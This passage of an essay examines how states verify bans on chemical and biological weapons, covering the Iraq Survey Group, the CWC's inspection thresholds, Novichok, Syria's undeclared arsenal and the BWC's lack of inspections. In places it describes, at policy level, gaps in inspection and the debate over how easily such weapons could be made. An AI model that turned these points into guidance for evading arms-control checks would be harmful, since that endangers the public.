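After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of military and intelligence staff, to look for the weapons. It could detain scientists and question them without Iraqi officials present, and Saddam Hussein's government could no longer punish them for talking. David Kay was in charge. He had led the nuclear team that photographed the convoy in 1991, and in September 2002 he had told Congress that the world would "soon face a nuclear-armed Iraq" unless it acted.

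The scientists said there were no weapons, and many Americans took this as a sign that they were still hiding something. At a Senate hearing in January 2004, Senator John Warner asked why scientists in custody were "not to be forthcoming if there was nothing to hide" (transcript reposted by Global Research, 2004). By then Kay had changed his mind. War Is Crime's *Piecing together the story of the weapons that weren't* reports the recollections of Rod Barton, an Australian biologist in the group. Barton said its inspectors already knew the main answers when the CIA's director, George Tenet, flew in that February and insisted that the weapons were out there.

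The group concluded later in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991, had ended its nuclear programme the same year and had no biological weapons left. It found only some old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to rebuild once sanctions ended. There was no written plan, so the evidence of his intentions came almost entirely from people, mainly detained officials.

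Some detainees and former officials did reveal things the UN had not known. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, led the Americans to parts and drawings he had buried in his garden in 1991. Biological scientists admitted that in 1991 they had poured away anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and had hidden this from UN inspectors because they feared him. The anthrax was gone, but their lie about how they had disposed of it made that harder to believe.

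Simple arithmetic shows why honest denials carried so little weight. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. She expects every scientist to deny it if there are none, and 95 per cent to deny it if there are some, because they are frightened. After one denial, her estimate should be:

**(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 79 per cent**

Ten independent denials would lower it only to about 71 per cent, and scientists who fear the same government are not independent witnesses. A denial is stronger evidence if it comes with something inspectors can check. In 2003 inspectors dug up two bombs at a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed biological weapons, and a laboratory identified anthrax DNA in them, according to UNMOVIC (2003). This supported Iraq's account but could not show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there.

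Missing records misled analysts in much the same way. They had good reason to be suspicious of a government that had forged papers and inflated its missile figures, but many assumed that Iraq still had everything it could not account for. Blix warned against this in June 2003, saying that items might exist but that nobody should conclude so merely because they were unaccounted for, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

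Witnesses who told Western governments what they expected to hear did more damage than those who denied everything. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted he had made them up. The United States had no embassy and few sources of its own in Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kay Says About-Face on Iraq Was 'No Eureka Moment'*, Kay came to think it had relied too much on defectors and exile groups.

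Inspectors on the ground did better when they had an object to examine. American officials claimed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The IAEA's inspectors examined the purchase records, factories and stocks of Iraq's rocket programme and concluded that the tubes were for small rockets. The Survey Group later confirmed this conclusion, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

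### The size of a programme and the chance of a leak

If scarce expertise made people the best source of evidence, insiders should have been most informative in the field with the fewest experts. In Iraq the biological programme seems to have been by far the smallest. The nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers (Davis and Kay, 1992, *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*). For the biological programme, Iraq reported a staff of 10 at the end of 1985 and about 18 after a move in 1987. UNSCOM had not verified those figures, and they leave out the later expansion at Al Hakam, but even if Iraq understated them tenfold, the biological staff would still have been far smaller than the nuclear one.

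Insiders revealed more about Iraq's nuclear programme than about its biological one. An engineer exposed the calutrons within months, and payrolls helped inspectors gauge the nuclear programme's size. UNSCOM had to infer the biological programme from imports and buildings until the government admitted to it. One likely reason is that the nuclear programme employed far more people. If one insider in 5,000 defects, a programme of 27,000 people would produce about five defectors on average, while a programme of 50 would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing any. On this reasoning, a shortage of specialists makes it harder to learn about a programme from insiders.

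That is a guess based on one country, and the record is too thin to confirm it. There is no comparable staff figure for the chemical programme. The available figures also cover only the people who worked on each weapon, while the expertise argument is about how many Iraqis could have done so. UNMOVIC's total of 14 private interviews does not separate chemists from biologists or missile engineers, so it cannot be used to compare what each group disclosed. Kamel's defection exposed all the programmes at once, so it does not help to compare them either.

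## Chemical weapons: declarations and plant inspections where the skills are common

While UNSCOM was searching Iraq in the early 1990s, negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which would let inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. They could not count on a shortage of specialists, because any country with a pesticide, plastics or pharmaceutical industry employs chemists and process engineers who could learn to make chemical weapons, and its plants already have pumps and reaction vessels. Yet the CWC provides for strict inspections, while the biological treaty has no inspectors. This makes the CWC the strongest counterexample to the simple claim that expertise decides what states can verify.

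### A ban by purpose, with lists for the inspectors

The treaty defines a weapon by its intended use, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It covers every toxic chemical, including those that nobody has invented yet, so a government cannot escape the ban by altering a molecule.

Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical and ask what it is for. The negotiators therefore added three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors routinely go. Schedule 1 contains agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulphur mustard. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, including an ingredient of ballpoint ink that can also be made into sulphur mustard. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such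 as phosgene.

Other plants make none of the listed chemicals but produce "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes most carbon compounds. Their products may be harmless, but some of these plants could switch to making weapons agents, especially if they already work with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The thresholds below come from the treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

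| Group | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection | All declared facilities | 24 hours | Not fixed |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
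| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The more civilian uses a chemical has, the more of it a company can make before becoming subject to inspection. These thresholds suit a treaty about armies, whose declared stocks came to 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA, but they are far too high to catch someone who wants a few litres.

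### One plant over a year

Suppose a factory uses 15 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical that must be declared above 1 tonne and makes the plant subject to inspection above 10. Its government must send the OPCW a forecast of the factory's work with the chemical at least 60 days before the year begins. If the company later plans an extra production run, the government must report it at least five days before it starts. The government must then report what the factory actually did within 90 days after the year ends.

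The declaration gives the plant's owner, address and capacity, the quantities it made, used, imported and exported, and the purpose. The treaty does not require the names, qualifications or number of the chemists.

The OPCW should first inspect a newly declared factory of this size within a year. After that, it decides how often to return based on factors such as how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons agents. It must choose dates the company cannot predict. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which arranges inspections there, publishes a guide for plant managers that covers the process from the first notification to the follow-up.

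After the opening briefing, inspectors can follow the chemical through the plant, from the delivery area along the feed pipes to the reaction vessels, storage tanks and waste treatment. They check that the plant is making no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities match the declaration and that none of the ingredient has gone elsewhere. The plant's own staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the government can keep duplicates.

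The inspectors give the site their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing. They complete a confidential report within ten days, and the government can add comments before it goes to the OPCW's director-general. If the report leaves doubts that the government cannot clear up, the director-general must inform the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

The rules are looser at an ordinary organic chemicals plant. Inspectors can stay for up to a day, and they see records only if the government agrees that this would help.

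In a typical year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at other organic chemicals plants. Nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so it visited about 5 per cent of them. For the last group, of a little over 4,000 sites, the figure was about 4 per cent. If inspectors chose among these sites purely at random, the chance that a given plant would receive at least one visit in ten years would be:

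**1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34 per cent**

Inspectors can visit a smaller share of sites in countries with large chemical industries. The treaty limits each state's combined inspections at Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals sites to three plus 5 per cent of the number it declares, with a maximum of 20 a year. A state with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. States with 340 or more sites reach the maximum, so inspectors can visit just over 1 per cent of the sites each year in a state with 1,500.

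The OPCW has watched weapons and former weapons plants far more closely. It had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026). States had destroyed 74 production plants and converted another 23 to peaceful use. For ten years after conversion, inspectors can enter the plant at any time and observe every area and activity.

### Questions for the staff

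The treaty's Verification Annex, which sets out inspection procedures, gives inspectors an express right to interview anyone who works at a site they are inspecting. The IAEA has no such express right. This suggests that scarce expertise is not why states let inspectors question people, since nuclear expertise is scarcer than chemical expertise but the nuclear agreements have the weaker rule.

The right is narrow, however. A government representative must be present and can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes to the government in writing. The inspectors can record a refusal in their report but cannot compel an answer. It is useful to ask an operator what was in a tank last week, because the inspectors can check the reply against the logs and a sample. An employee who wanted to reveal a secret programme would have to do it in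 front of an official, an arrangement UNMOVIC tried to avoid in Iraq.

The treaty also forbids members to help anyone else acquire chemical weapons, which would cover lending a weapons chemist to another country, but it provides no routine way to check whether members comply with this ban. A chemist can change jobs or move abroad without changing the quantities her old plant declares.

### How the industry came to accept inspectors

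In April 1984 US Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that included short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union objected at first, partly because the draft was aimed at government facilities and most Soviet industry belonged to the state. When the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, Western governments had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see at their own defence sites. By 1991 the United States was backing a weaker version that gave the inspected state more control over access.

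Governments tested the rules at their own chemical plants and military bases. British trials at sensitive sites suggested that a host could hide unrelated secrets and still answer the inspectors' question. A record of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, shows that Spain submitted a report on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992. It also lists papers from Poland and Norway on taking and handling samples.

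Chemical companies took part in the trials and advised negotiators on the rules. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries declared their support for a ban. Some Western firms had supplied Iraq's and Libya's chemical weapons programmes, and the rest did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. Companies also sought and got limits on the paperwork and protection for their trade secrets.

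Trade gave companies another reason to support the treaty. Three years after it took effect, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The main American industry association urged the Senate to ratify, warning that companies could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

The negotiators protected secrets through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computer displays and ask inspectors to pick only some of the buildings to inspect. It can also limit laboratory analysis to checking samples for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

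The limit on analysis works because a laboratory can find a nerve agent without learning how the company makes its pesticide. This depends on the chemistry of the weapon and would be just as true if chemists were rare. The number of plants limited how often inspectors could visit each one, but states still let them in.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The treaty gives the accused state little chance to block a challenge inspection. The accusing state names a site and explains its suspicion. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The accused state may learn of the request just 12 hours before the team lands.

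The inspected state can then argue about the boundary of the site and the terms of access, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Including the 12 hours' notice, it could have five days to clean up. In the meantime, inspectors can take samples around the edge of the site and check vehicles that leave, so it would be hard to get a lorry full of barrels past them. They may not search departing staff or their private cars, so a scientist could leave with her notes.

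No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that the United States publicly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but did not request an inspection there. An accuser has to give the basis for its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. If inspectors go to the wrong building and find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay. A powerful ally of the accused state can retaliate in other ways, even if it cannot gather the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection.

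States have preferred to invite the OPCW onto their own territory. Britain did this after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and Ukraine did so in 2024 after alleged attacks there. Inspectors can identify a chemical on such a visit, but they cannot search the suspected attacker's laboratories.

The OPCW's director-general told the Council in October 2025 that allegations of chemical weapons use were increasing, but that his staff could not initiate an investigation themselves (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The Council's agenda still includes a regular report on whether the staff are ready to carry out a challenge inspection.

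### Aum Shinrikyo

Defenders of the expertise claim can reply that the CWC works where cheating is easiest to see. Inspectors count declared stockpiles and visit declared plants, but they are much less likely to find a small secret laboratory, where common skills matter most. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo ran such a laboratory before the treaty took effect.

The group had thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists. Its leading chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and his education was ordinary. Members bought what they needed through front companies. They released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people at the time, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands.

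Aum also built a plant near Mount Fuji that it hoped would produce about 70 tonnes of sarin. The plant leaked, made workers ill and never came close to its target. The group rushed to make an impure batch for the subway attack. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and emphasised how much the group had to learn through practice and how often it failed. A competent chemist with money could make enough to kill people in a train, but industrial production needed engineering skills that the group lacked and that chemists don't generally have.

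Routine inspections would probably not have helped, because Aum would not have declared its laboratory and inspectors would have had no reason to go there. A challenge inspection would have required another government to accuse Japan. Japanese police did find chemical traces linked to sarin near the group's compound in late 1994, after neighbours had complained of a smell. A newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack, but the police were slow to act on it.

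In a note on terrorism, OPCW (2026) describes full implementation of the treaty as "in itself a contribution" to counter-terrorism. Against a group like Aum, that contribution would come mostly from national laws. Members must make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people in their territory, which gives their police grounds to intervene. Aum's case supports the reply about small covert work, but is weaker evidence about agreements between states, where the OPCW's inspectors check compliance.

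### Mirzayanov and the undeclared nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov worked at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons research, in Moscow, where part of his job was to ensure that escaping traces did not reveal the institute's work to foreign intelligence services. In 1991 and 1992 he told the press that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, and that work had continued while Moscow was negotiating the ban. Russia arrested him in October 1992 and put him on trial for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994.

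Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile of any member, and finished destroying it in 2017 under OPCW inspection. It never declared the new agents. In 2018, attackers used one of them in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and said it had never had such a programme.

Inspectors correctly counted 40,000 tonnes of weapons without learning what Mirzayanov had already made public. But the treaty gave them no procedure for acting on a scientist's word. Only a member state could have requested an inspection of the institute, and none did. The general purpose criterion had always made the agents illegal as weapons, but states added them to Schedule 1 only after the Salisbury poisoning, in a change that took effect in June 2020. Governments had known of his claims since before the treaty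 opened for signature, so they did not need more information from scientists to start asking questions.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes, after a attack with sarin-filled rockets near Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients at 26 locations. Foreign ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country by mid-2014, an impressive success in the middle of a civil war.

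OPCW experts soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. At a military research site, they found traces linked to nerve agents, and Syria's declaration did not explain them. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but many of the experts' questions were still open a decade later. The inspectors knew from the chemical traces and inconsistent paperwork that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the missing weapons.

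Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons. In 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to hold them responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Russia protected its ally at the UN Security Council. A challenge inspection might have got a team into a suspected site, but the country requesting it would have had to choose the right site.

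After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors to look wherever they needed to. On their first three deployments in 2025, the inspectors visited nine locations, five of them undeclared (OPCW, 2025). By early 2026 they had visited 20 locations and interviewed experts from the old programme. More than 100 locations may have played some part in the programme (OPCW, 2026). In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

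The Associated Press reported in *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) that inspectors reached several high-priority undeclared sites in Syria in May 2026 and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Syria's delegation to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in one of the 2017 attacks and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used near Damascus in 2013, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). It also reported ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storage. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the findings "a momentous discovery", according to Guldogan's *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (2026).

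These 79 munitions had belonged to a national army and were not made in a small laboratory, so the gap in the CWC is wider than the reply about covert chemists suggests. Inspectors can miss a whole arsenal if the state does not declare it and nobody can tell them which building to enter, as they missed Libya's hidden mustard shells. The Syrian buildings would have been just as hard to find if the country had had fewer chemists.

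People who had worked on the programme became more useful once the government that employed them was gone. Syria told the OPCW that it had detained 18 people, including senior officers and former experts from the research centre behind the programme. It said its own searches and investigations had located the sites, but did not say how much of the information came from witnesses and how much from documents.

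In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons that Syria had destroyed under verification since 2014. Early in November they found what was probably more equipment for making or using such weapons. By then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The inspectors had essentially the same powers under the treaty as they had under Assad, but the government now wanted them to find the weapons.

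## Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

In Syria the OPCW had legal powers that it could not fully use until the government changed. No organization has comparable powers under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which does not require members to declare their laboratories. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused state or its ally may hold a veto.

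### How the treaty came to have no inspectors

By the late 1960s both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the decision came just as 25 years of American work had produced usable weapons. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

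Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear ones. Large trials at sea had suggested that the agents could infect people over a wide area, so the weapons probably would have worked, but commanders had no good use for them. Living agents take days to make people ill, and the wind may carry them the wrong way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not. Another reason for a ban was the fear that skills would spread, as some scientists warned that poorer countries would learn from American research how to kill cheaply on a large scale.

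Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in 1968 and submitted a draft in July 1969. British officials said openly that verification in the usual sense was impossible, because the organisms had medical and veterinary uses and people could grow them quickly and cheaply without special facilities. This is the best evidence for the common explanation, since production is only that easy where the skills are widespread. But the officials also said verification was impossible for chemical weapons, which states later agreed to inspect.

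The British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union, which resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for most of the Cold War, at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts without the British procedure for investigations. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it had very little to lose from a treaty that required others to do the same, even without inspections.

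American officials insisted that a ban on chemical weapons, unlike the biological ban, would need verification, and it took another two decades to negotiate. They demanded inspectors for chemical weapons because their own forces might want those weapons in a war, so they thought the United States would lose more if the other side cheated. A difference in expertise cannot explain the decision, since chemists and microbiologists were both easy to find.

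The timing also rules out one popular version of the expertise claim, which blames modern biotechnology for the lack of inspections. Negotiators settled the treaty's text in 1971, two years before Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published their method for moving genes between organisms, and five years before the founding of Genentech, one of the first companies to use it commercially. The later spread of genetic engineering could still help explain why states never added inspections.

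### The Soviet programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for developing drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat's institutes worked on weapons alongside older military laboratories, and estimates of the programme's total workforce run to about 60,000. Other governments could photograph the buildings from space, but a weapons institute looks much like a vaccine institute from above.

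The first strong sign of a violation came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, and the convention gave nobody the right to go and check. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city in 1992. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two Russian pathologists had hidden tissue samples, and families could say where the victims had been on the day of the accident. Nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

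Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. He described a network of institutes far larger than Western analysts had believed. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leadership in 1990. They did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and they did not want to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev while he was ending the Cold War.

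In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned the buildings and prepared answers. But the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and they saw features that were hard to reconcile with civilian work, such as chambers for testing explosions. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a junior employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox virus, which the Soviet Union was supposed to hold only in Moscow. Senior officials then tried to retract the answer. It was useful because no official had coached the employee, and because it contradicted what the Soviet Union had told the World Health Organization.

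Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, joined a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. He later wrote that he had expected to find an American weapons programme but saw only abandoned buildings and civilian or defensive research. He emigrated to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek, and described the whole Soviet programme to American officials. Other evidence supports his account of how Biopreparat worked, but specialists dispute some of his claims about which agents it had engineered.

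Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme throughout the Cold War, as New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another, and they exchanged visits to non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. The Russians asked to see commercial drug plants in return for access to their own, and they treated a disused wartime plant in Indiana as evidence of hidden American capacity. The exchanges then stalled over access to military sites. Western visitors never entered the three main Russian military institutes under the agreement, and the US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme.

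Pasechnik and Alibek did more to reveal the Soviet violation than satellites or diplomacy had. But the programme employed tens of thousands of people and still ran for sixteen years before the first of the two defected. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and few of the staff knew the programme's full extent. Both defectors were senior managers, as Hussein Kamel was in Iraq, and what they knew about other institutes' work was at least as valuable as their laboratory skills.

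The visits also weaken the claim that biological work is impossible to inspect. At large sites, trained visitors with a good tip noticed inconsistencies. The trilateral process failed because the Russian military kept visitors out of the most important places, and most inspection systems fail in the same way.

### Declarations about laboratories and scientists

After Sverdlovsk, members looked for ways to reassure one another without rewriting the treaty. At review conferences in 1986 and 1991, they agreed to exchange information every year using forms known as confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons programmes.

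Two of the forms concerned scientists. On one, governments reported how they encouraged biologists to publish their results. On the other, which members dropped in 2011, they listed conferences and exchanges where biologists could meet foreign colleagues. A laboratory has more difficulty hiding its work if its staff publish and receive visitors, and a sudden stop in publication can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and guessed that the work had become secret. But publications are weak evidence that a laboratory is not working on weapons, because Biopreparat's scientists published ordinary research too.

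For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the members sent in their forms in a typical year, though the share has recently risen to a little over half. Nobody checks whether the forms are accurate or complete, so a cheating state can leave out the relevant laboratory. Russia's form for 1992 acknowledged the Soviet offensive programme, but Britain and the United States considered it incomplete.

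The 1991 conference also asked government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. Their study, VEREX, ran from March 1992 to September 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite images, audits of records and sampling. The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could help.

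One measure for use during visits was interviewing staff. The experts thought staff could clear up ambiguities and explain what equipment was for, but recognised that a government could coach them and that questions might stray into commercial secrets. They therefore considered interviews together with visual inspection, audits and sampling. The 21 measures also included the systematic reading of scientific publications, but not a register of microbiologists.

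### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1995 members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification to the convention. By March 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some other sites. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of these and investigated suspected violations. Investigating a suspected site would have needed majority support on the organisation's council, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

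On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the text, even with amendments. He argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, because declarations would cover only some of the many ordinary sites capable of weapons work. He also said visits would put defence research and companies' confidential information at risk. The administration worried that the protocol would weaken controls on exports to suspect countries.

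Supporters replied that inspectors can be useful without finding every violation, because a state that might be visited has to work to disguise what it is doing and may make mistakes. They added that the CWC already protected secrets through managed access, and that the protocol included similar safeguards. They also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the provisions for visits and then rejected the text for being weak. The American objections were at least compatible with one another, because an inspector could miss a weapon and still learn something valuable about a company's product.

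Trade secrets were a harder problem for biological inspections than for chemical ones. A laboratory can test a chemical sample for nerve agents without learning much else, but a sample of a company's production strain is a living copy of what the company wants to protect. The main American drug industry association opposed routine visits. European drug companies had similar secrets, yet the European Union supported the protocol. If a large and skilled biotechnology industry had made inspections unacceptable, EU members should have opposed the protocol too.

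The American government also had its own classified defence projects, several of which The New York Times revealed in September 2001. In one, Pentagon specialists had built a small germ plant from equipment sold on the open market, though they made only harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. The project supported Mahley's point that a small plant is hard to detect, and the government would have had to consider declaring work of this kind. It is weaker evidence of how common the skills were, because professionals built the plant.

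The negotiations ended that year without a protocol. The United States was one of several obstacles. China, Iran, Pakistan and others objected to parts of the text, especially on export controls, and Russia wanted fixed definitions and thresholds that many Western governments thought would create loopholes. But most other delegations had been willing to work from the chairman's text, and no one tried to finish it without the United States.

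The spread of biotechnology therefore explains part of the failure. It increased the number of sites that inspectors might need to visit, which Mahley cited directly in his argument, and the number of companies with secrets to protect. But under the CWC, states had already accepted inspections at thousands of chemical sites, with inspectors visiting only a small sample each year. They could have chosen a similar compromise for biology, and most were trying to reach one.

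### Talks on verification in 2026

Members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022, when their review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and international cooperation. The group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block the result.

By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they are to a final agreement, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if they cannot agree on the whole. On the first day of the session, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had already accepted in private. Iran and Russia had raised objections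 at recent sessions, and a week earlier their ministers had promised to cooperate more closely on the convention.

On verification, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. By the last day, delegations had settled nearly all the points on what future verification talks might cover. Even a successful report would create only one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, without introducing inspections. Members would discuss verification in a further working group.

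CBW Events judged that the hardest dispute was over sanctions and export licences. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. This dispute is about trade and control, so the number of trained biologists does not settle it.

The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference is in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether they should work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

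Political explanations have some statistical support. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored arms control agreements on features such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The BWC scored 18.82 out of 100, against 58.69 for START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They attributed low scores like the BWC's to the politics of the negotiations more than to the danger of the weapons. The scores depend on weights they chose themselves. They also did not include a measure of expertise, so their comparison cannot show how much the spread of skills mattered.

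### How scarce the skills are

Governments have mostly talked about biological weapons as though the skills to make them were common, but two American scholars, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, argue that tacit knowledge is a high barrier. Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draw on interviews with former weapons scientists and other researchers.

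When the Soviet programme moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff had the documents, generous funding and experienced colleagues from older sites. They still needed years to make the process work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses how the programme was managed. Secrecy kept Soviet teams apart, so they could not easily learn from one another's failures. Iraq had money and trained scientists too, but its biological weapons remained crude.

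Aum Shinrikyo had even less success with biological weapons than with sarin. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. The FBI concluded that a single person had prepared the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, which suggests that an attack does not need a large team. But its suspect was an army scientist with decades of experience of anthrax.

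If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, biological weapons require rare skills but common ingredients. A system shaped by scarce expertise should therefore monitor specialists closely, but the BWC does not. The explanation based on scarce material does predict the treaty's weak checks. This evidence is limited, however, because negotiators acted on what they believed. If they wrongly thought that anyone could make the weapons, that belief could have discouraged them from seeking verification even though there were few real experts.

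Scientists at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, think the barrier is lower. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people can learn routine laboratory skills in days to months but need years to develop the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that lacking this judgement is a real obstacle for novices. But they argue that the simplest routes to causing harm require only the routine skills, and that secondary-school students can acquire these.

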